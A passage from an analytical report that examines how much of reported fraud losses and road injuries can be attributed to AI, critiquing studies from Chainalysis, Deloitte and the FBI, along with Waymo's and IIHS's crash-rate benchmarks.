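Finally, the table covers only scammers' use of AI, but banks and payment companies also use it to detect fraud. Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, reports that JPMorgan uses language models to look for signs of email fraud and that Mastercard uses AI to judge whether a transaction is genuine. When a bank blocks a fraudulent payment, the intended victim has no loss to report. An estimate of AI's net effect on fraud would therefore have to subtract prevented losses, which the complaint data do not include.

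### Why money is harder to attribute than cases

AI can change how much a victim loses as well as whether the victim loses anything. Suppose that scammers approach 1,000 people. Without AI, 10 would lose $5,000 each, or $50,000 in total. With AI, 15 lose $10,000 each, or $150,000 in total. The number of victims rises by a factor of 1.5 and total losses by a factor of 3, so a third of the cases and two thirds of the losses are excess. Half of the additional $100,000 comes from the 5 new victims and half from the 10 who would have lost something anyway.

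A study that counts victims would therefore give the wrong multiplier for the FBI's dollar figures. Neither number shows how much more often AI-assisted messages succeed, because AI also makes messages cheaper to send. In general,

$$m=\frac{\text{attempts with AI}}{\text{attempts without}}\times\frac{\text{success rate with AI}}{\text{success rate without}}\times\frac{\text{average loss with AI}}{\text{average loss without}}$$

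If scammers sent four times as many messages, each half as likely to succeed, total losses would double even though AI had made each message less effective.

A few large losses also dominate the totals. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and lost 39% of the money. Investment scams make up 19% of the AI-related complaints but 71% of the losses, which explains most of the difference between the average AI-related complaint, at about $39,900, and the average complaint of any kind, at $20,700. Within investment scams, the averages are much closer, at about $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $117,000 for the rest. AI may not cause even this gap, since people who lose more may look harder for an explanation.

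In smaller categories, a single case can substantially change total losses. In January 2024, an employee in Hong Kong sent $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes of her colleagues. One such loss in the FBI's 2025 data would have increased the AI-related total for business email compromise by more than 80%, while the number of cases would have risen only from 135 to 136.

### Could existing studies supply the multiplier?

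*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment comparing AI with human operators in romance-baiting, a scam in which the scammer builds an online relationship over weeks and then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds where trafficked or coerced workers each manage dozens of conversations. In the experiment, participants trusted the AI partner more than the human one, and 46% did a task when the AI asked, compared with 18% when a human operator asked.

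The ratio of those rates is 2.6, which would make 61% of AI-involved losses attributable to AI. But doing a small task is an early step, and many people who take it would never send their savings. The experiment also compares success per conversation, while much of AI's value to a syndicate may come from holding more conversations at once. The experiment is good evidence that software can build trust at least as well as people, which makes a multiplier above 1 plausible for these scams, but it is weak evidence for any particular number.

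Phishing research has similar limits. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) tested how convincing people found AI-written phishing emails with four levels of detail about their workplace. The participants knew the emails were simulations and reported what they thought they would do. The study had no human-written emails for comparison. The paper does not claim to estimate how often real attacks succeed, and it describes earlier findings on the persuasiveness of AI-written phishing as mixed.

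Data from real scams measure the right outcome, money. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, compared scam operations with and without payments to sellers of AI tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*, those with such payments took $3.2 million each and the others $719,000, a ratio of about 4.5. If AI multiplied losses by that ratio, about $695 million of the FBI's $893 million would be attributable to it.

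The gap Chainalysis found between the takings of scam operations that buy AI and those that don't is probably not causal. Large operations can afford more tools, and some may have bought AI with the proceeds of earlier success. Suppose that large operations take $4 million and small ones $500,000, whether or not they use AI. If 77% of the AI buyers are large, compared with 6% of the others, the averages are $3.2 million and $710,000. These are almost exactly the figures Chainalysis found, even though AI has no effect in this example. According to Investment Executive, Chainalysis identified AI users by their purchases through blockchain payments, so a gang that used a free chatbot would count as a traditional operation. This error would work in the other direction, making the two groups look more alike than they are.

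The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* adds that the AI-linked operations generated 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others. It concludes that they reached more people and converted more of them into victims. Wider reach is plausible, since AI removes the need to staff every conversation, but the data can't show a higher conversion rate because they do not include failed approaches. The AI-linked operations had nine times as many daily transfers but only 4.5 times the revenue, so if both groups operated for the same length of time, the average AI-linked transfer was worth about half as much.

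INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, has since made the broader claim that AI-enhanced fraud is "4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods". The identical ratio suggests that this is the Chainalysis figure, which describes revenue from cryptocurrency scams. Profit also depends on costs, which Chainalysis did not compare.

Changes over time are no more reliable for estimating the multiplier. Chainalysis reported that the average payment to cryptocurrency scams rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025, and attributed part of the increase to AI. Over the same period, the average loss per investment-scam complaint to the FBI fell from about $137,000 to $118,500. The two series measure different things, since one victim may make many payments and most victims never file a complaint. The first series would give a multiplier of about 3.5, while the second would imply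 that AI had reduced the size of losses.

None of these studies can supply the multiplier. The best source might be records that police seize from scam compounds. If some teams received AI tools months before others, researchers could compare how each team's takings changed, which would control for lasting differences between large and small operations.

### Deepfake investment scams

Even without a multiplier, one can ask whether AI-assisted scams are becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues tried to answer this for online investment scams that use deepfake video, images or voices. They asked how many US residents exposed to these scams lost money in 2024 and in 2025, and concluded that the trend was unclassifiable.

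Mengesha and colleagues' count of victims was very uncertain. The AI Incident Database had 13 matching entries for 2024, covering between 13 and 1,101 victims, and 21 for 2025, covering between 23 and 970,166. They therefore used the FBI's figures for all investment scams, which rose from about 48,000 complaints in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 85% of these involved cryptocurrency schemes, which the FBI associates with synthetic media. Scaling up the cryptocurrency complaints for under-reporting gives about 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. But this treats every cryptocurrency investment scam as a deepfake scam, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell how many were.

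Exposure was even harder to measure because, as with cyberattacks, most failed attempts go unreported. The number of Americans whom scammers could reach online was not a useful measure because it had little room to grow, with about 96% of adults already using the internet. Security companies had reported large increases, including a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts at call centres between 2024 and 2025, but these figures cover other kinds of attack and partly reflect how hard each company looked.

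Harm and exposure had therefore both probably risen, but the evidence could not show which had risen faster. Mengesha and colleagues thought exposure probably had, which would mean that a typical attempt had become less likely to succeed, but they did not consider this guess firm enough for a classification. They were right to abstain, because the harm estimate depended on an unknown share of deepfakes and there was no usable number for exposure.

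### The $40 billion forecast

The most widely quoted forecast is from Deloitte, which predicted in 2024 that generative AI could help push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. Deloitte scored each of the 26 types of crime in the FBI's data for its risk from generative AI, then assumed a growth rate for each type under conservative, base and aggressive adoption of AI by criminals. It based the scores and rates on past trends and the judgment of its own fraud specialists, not on a measured effect of AI.

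Deloitte's starting figure of $12.3 billion includes nearly all of the $12.5 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI in 2023 for internet crime of every kind. The forecast therefore covers total losses in a world where criminals use AI, and most of those losses may have nothing to do with AI. Auto Finance News describes both of the forecast's figures as losses "tied to gen AI". That would make AI responsible for almost all reported American internet crime losses in the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

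The $40 billion also appears to be the aggressive scenario. The Daily Hodl (2024) gives the base case as $30 billion, and Biometric Update puts the conservative one at about $22 billion. With steady growth, the scenarios imply 2025 totals of roughly $16 billion (conservative), $19 billion (base) and $22 billion (aggressive). The actual total was $20.9 billion, so as a forecast of all reported losses, Deloitte's projection has done well so far. But its aggressive scenario for business email compromise, $11.5 billion in 2027, looks much too high, because those losses were $3.0 billion in 2025 and would have to nearly quadruple in two years.

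Estimating AI's share of the losses requires a second forecast, of fraud without generative AI, even if the forecast of the total is perfect. Deloitte did not publish one, and AI's share depends heavily on the growth rate assumed. If losses would have grown by 20% a year without generative AI, they would have reached $25.5 billion by 2027, and AI would account for $14.5 billion of the $40 billion. At 30% a year, AI would account for only $4.9 billion.

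Past growth does not settle which rate to use. The FBI recorded losses of $4.2 billion in 2020 and $10.3 billion in 2022, an increase of 57% a year, almost all of it before ChatGPT. From 2022 to 2025, losses grew by 27% a year. Projecting the earlier rate forward gives nearly $40 billion for 2025, almost twice the actual figure, which would imply that AI had prevented $19 billion of fraud in one year. More likely, the earlier surge had other causes, such as the pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom, and would have slowed with or without AI.

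## Road injuries and automated driving

Exposure is easier to measure for automated driving than for fraud. Nobody knows how many people scammers approach, but companies can count the miles their automated cars drive, and in the United States they must report many of the crashes. The attributable fraction may well be negative, meaning that automated driving prevents more injuries than it causes, because it avoids crashes caused by drivers who are drunk, texting or asleep.

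### What companies have to report

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required crash reports since 2021, under rules that distinguish driver assistance from automated driving. With Level 2 *driver assistance*, the car can both steer and control its speed, but a human has to pay attention throughout. An *automated driving system* (Levels 3 to 5) does all the driving in at least some conditions. A human may have to take over from a Level 3 system. A Level 4 system, such as a Waymo robotaxi, needs nobody at the wheel in the conditions it is designed for.

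NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current duties, which began on 16 June 2025.

| Type of crash | Automated driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
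| Other crash with more than $1,000 of property damage | Monthly report | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | Monthly report | No report |

A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so companies can't leave out crashes in which the system handed back control at the last moment. But the reports cover AI-involved crashes, whatever caused them. If a truck hits a robotaxi that is waiting at a red light, the company may have to report it even though a human driver would have been waiting there too.

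The order does not require companies to report mileage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for safety defects, and individual crashes matter more than rates for that purpose. Companies have also sometimes mislabelled driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, and NHTSA is working with them to correct this.

### Are crashes per mile falling?

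Mengesha and colleagues used these reports to study the trend. Reported automated-driving crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, and most of them damaged only property. Over the same period, estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.4. They classify this as a mitigating trend.

The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation, and both mileage figures look more like running totals than figures for one year. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles, which took several years to drive. Figures in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) imply that Waymo drove about 39 million driverless miles in 2024 and 50 million from 2021 to 2024. The total had reached 170.7 million by the end of 2025,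 according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so Waymo drove about 120 million miles that year. With these yearly figures, the rate falls from 13.6 to 8.5 crashes per million miles. Both rates are too high, because the crash counts include other companies' cars and cars with safety drivers, while the mileage figures leave them out.

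The change in the reporting rules is a bigger problem. Before June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that 78% were too minor for a reasonable person to have told the police. Suppose the $1,000 threshold halved reports per mile, and companies drove 60% of their 2025 miles after it took effect. Even with no improvement in safety, reported crashes per mile would then fall by 30%, from 13.6 to 9.5, which would explain most of the decline.

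Waymo's record since the change is a better starting point for a trend. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* counts 648 crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles, or 5.6 crashes per million miles.

Such a rate is also hard to compare with the rate for human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American average at about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, less than half of Waymo's rate, but this figure omits the many minor crashes that people never report to the police. It also counts crashes instead of vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, although each car was in a crash after 100. A company's figures count every crash involving one of its cars, so a comparable human figure has to count vehicles too. Waymo calculates that this correction alone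 raises the national rate for 2022 from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles.

### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, November 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The analysis counts any crash in which someone was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo, regardless of who was at fault.

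The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It then weights each part of a county by how much its own cars drive there, because crashes are more common in dense districts. If a robotaxi fleet does 80% of its driving downtown, the downtown crash rate gets 80% of the weight in its benchmark.

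The last step corrects for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of the total. If police records show 68 injury crashes, there were probably about 100, so the correction multiplies the human rate by 1/0.68, or 1.47. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national figure, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities.

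| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's rate varies little between cities, while the benchmark more than triples between Phoenix and San Francisco. The apparent benefit in each city therefore depends more on the benchmark than on how the robotaxis performed there.

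The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers. That is appropriate for a comparison with current traffic, but a robotaxi passenger might otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober professional driver. Waymo says it has found no public data for a comparison with taxis. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from recent model years. The similar results suggest that the better safety equipment in newer cars explains little of the gap.

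### Prevented crashes and the national effect

Waymo's relative risk is 0.67/3.77, or about 0.18. If a fleet with that relative risk had 100 injury crashes, human drivers would have had 100/0.18, or about 556, over the same miles, so the fleet prevented about 456. The prevented fraction, which divides prevented cases by expected ones, is 456/556, or 82%. The attributable fraction is −456/100, or −456%. Waymo actually had about 183 injury crashes, about 841 fewer than the 1,024 expected.

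These percentages apply only to miles that robotaxis drive. The prevented fraction for the whole country is 82% times the robotaxis' share of all miles. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or 200 million a year at that pace. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, so Waymo's share is about 0.006%. Multiplying by 0.82 gives 0.005%, or one injury crash prevented for every 20,000 expected. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because city streets have more crashes per mile than the average road. Even if the streets Waymo uses had three times the average crash rate, the effect would be only 0.015%, far too small to see in national statistics.

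At its current pace, Waymo would prevent about 620 injury crashes a year. If robotaxis drove 10% of all miles with the same relative risk, they would prevent about 8% of injury crashes. However, it would be a guess to assume the same 82% reduction in snow, on country roads and on freeways.

### Injuries that a safer system can still cause

A fleet that prevents 456 crashes on balance may still cause some. Suppose that 80 of its 100 crashes would also have happened with human drivers. The fleet then caused the other 20 and prevented 476.

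Determining legal fault does not identify those 20 crashes. About 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, the type with the smallest reduction, 48%. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers, but that other drivers ran into Waymo's cars only 40% less often, a reduction that could be due to chance. The rear driver is usually at fault. But if a robotaxi brakes for a shadow that a human driver would have ignored, the crash is attributable to both the robotaxi and the driver who followed too closely.

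Automated cars can also make mistakes that few people would. On 5 November 2026, according to Sataua, three Waymo cars drove into a closed-off construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had done the same after similar incidents in May and gradually resumed the rides from late July.

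Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no vehicles collided in the recent incidents, so the incidents don't add to its count of injury crashes. The 82% figure also excludes freeways. The regulator can therefore be right about the freeway hazard even if Waymo is right about city streets.

The construction closure also shows why past crash rates are an incomplete guide to this kind of risk. Every car in a fleet may run the same software and misread a row of cones in the same way, whereas a person who misreads them endangers only one stretch of road. A fault that appears only in rare conditions could go unnoticed for millions of miles and then affect several cars in one night. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Sataua interviewed, adds that Waymo's software keeps changing, so many of the recorded miles were driven by versions that no longer exist.

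### Can a company's own analysis be trusted?

Waymo has an interest in the result, but its crash data come from reports that federal law requires, and failing to report properly carries penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. Waymo also publishes a list of the crashes it counted, so other researchers can check its work. The mileage is harder to check because the company supplies it voluntarily, but the whole reduction would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its mileage more than fivefold.

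Waymo states that it must report every crash with an alleged injury, but the order has been narrower since June 2025. If another car bumps a robotaxi, a passenger has a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital, and the damage is below $1,000, the company doesn't have to report the crash. Waymo's release notes (2025) explain how the company incorporated the new rules into its data. Even if a fifth of its injury crashes were missing from the data, the reduction would still be about 78%.

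The best reply to the suspicion of bias is the study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and at least two had to agree. They used this method instead of Waymo's correction for under-reporting. They then compared the crashes they judged reportable with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways.

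| Crashes per million miles, 2021–2024 | Waymo | Human drivers | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury crashes | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |

The relative risk for injuries is almost the same as Waymo's figure of 0.18, but it is based on only 14 injury crashes. The severity of another seven crashes was unknown. If every crash of unknown severity, whether it involved Waymo or human drivers, had caused an injury, the relative risk would be about 0.25.

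The two studies have similar ratios but different human rates, 1.49 in one (the IIHS benchmark) and 3.77 in the other. Under-reporting accounts for part of the difference, and Waymo's weighting towards dense districts probably accounts for much of the rest. A severe test is to compare Waymo's own rate of 0.67 with the IIHS benchmark corrected only for under-reporting, which is 1.49/0.68, or about 2.2. The reduction is still 69%. Some benefit on these streets is therefore well established, although its size is uncertain.

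A safety benefit over human drivers has not been established for companies other than Waymo. Using data from San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found about 14 crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and 59 to 64 for Cruise's. Cruise's rate was well above the paper's benchmark for human drivers. An average for "automated driving" would have hidden the difference between the two companies. Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

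### Too few miles to judge deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that even 271 million miles of driving provide little evidence about their rate. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes on average over that distance, and by chance they would have had none about a third of the time.

*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) reports a calculation of how far automated vehicles must drive to show that they are safer than human drivers. If human drivers have one fatal crash every 65 million miles, the chance of driving $n$ million miles without one is $e^{-n/65}$. This falls to 1% at about 300 million miles, so driving that far without a fatal crash would show with 99% confidence that an automated fleet is safer than human drivers. If the fleet has one fatal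 crash, the distance needed rises to about 430 million miles.

Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it says it has driven too little to detect a difference. It does report that crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% rarer than the benchmark: about three occurred, against 58 expected. Waymo takes severity from police reports and marks it as unknown if it can't obtain one, so the count could miss some serious crashes. Three missed cases would reduce the 95% to 90%. The company also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and reports that its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the system would prevent many deaths, but a simulation of past crashes can't include new kinds that automation might cause.

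### Empty cars and additional traffic

Robotaxis drive many miles with nobody inside. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in police-reportable crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Six of those 31 crashes caused an injury or were of unknown severity, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with occupied vehicles. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries at the same rate as the occupied cars' crashes, the relative risk would rise from 0.19 to about 0.26. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%.

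Empty driving matters more for the comparison world. The benchmark assumes that a human would otherwise have driven every robotaxi mile, but nobody drives an empty taxi to a robotaxi depot if there are no robotaxis. Let $k$ be the number of robotaxi miles for each human-driven mile they replace. The reduction in crashes is then

$$1-k\times RR$$

If robotaxis drive 1.5 miles for each mile they replace, the reduction in crashes is 1 − 1.5 × 0.18, or 73% instead of 82%. At three miles it is 46%, and above about 5.6 miles the robotaxis add crashes.

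Waymo replies that it would have to increase total traffic by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. That threshold doesn't follow from the crash rates. For trips that replace driving, the company's case is stronger than it claims, since robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for each mile they replace before crashes increased. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey, or that nobody would otherwise have made, can add to road injuries even if total traffic barely grows. Researchers could estimate $k$ by surveying passengers about how they would otherwise have travelled, if companies also published their empty mileage.

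### Driver assistance

The evidence for Waymo does not apply to Level 2 driver assistance, which is far more widely available. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that driver assistance has different risks, because supervising a machine is monotonous and wears down people's attention, and many drivers trust the technology too much. A crash may therefore require both a system error and a driver who has stopped watching.

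There is no reliable estimate of automated driving's net effect on road injuries. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* counts more than 2,400 reported crashes with driver assistance and nearly 340 with automated driving between July 2021 and November 2023. Those counts can't show which is more dangerous, because far more cars have driver assistance and companies don't have to report how far people drive with it switched on. Manufacturers only have to report crashes they learn about, so a company whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one whose cars don't.

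Tesla has published mileage-based crash rates for Autopilot, its Level 2 system. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out two problems with these rates. Tesla revised its past rates in January 2023, even for categories whose definitions had not changed. Also, until November 2022, drivers used Level 2 systems almost entirely on freeways, which differ greatly from other roads.

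Differences in road type alone can make driver assistance appear much safer. Suppose that cars crash once per million miles on freeways and three times per million miles on other roads, with or without driver assistance. If people do 95% of their assisted driving on freeways but only 30% of their unassisted driving there, the overall rates are 1.1 crashes per million miles with assistance and 2.4 without. Comparing these rates would suggest that the system prevents more than half of crashes, even though it has no effect in this example.

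There is evidence that automatic emergency braking, which intervenes only when a crash is imminent, reduces crashes. Waymo cites a reduction of about 50% in crashes where a car hits the vehicle in front, which make up about a quarter of all crashes. If no car had the feature now, fitting it to every car would prevent about one crash in eight. There is no comparable evidence for systems that steer for long periods while a human watches.

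A manufacturer could test its Level 2 system by activating it immediately for a random group of buyers and a year later for the rest, then comparing total crashes per car. The total would include crashes with the system off, because people who get used to assistance may also drive differently without it. One commenter asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 from the reporting order, but the agency refused because the reports have contributed to numerous investigations.
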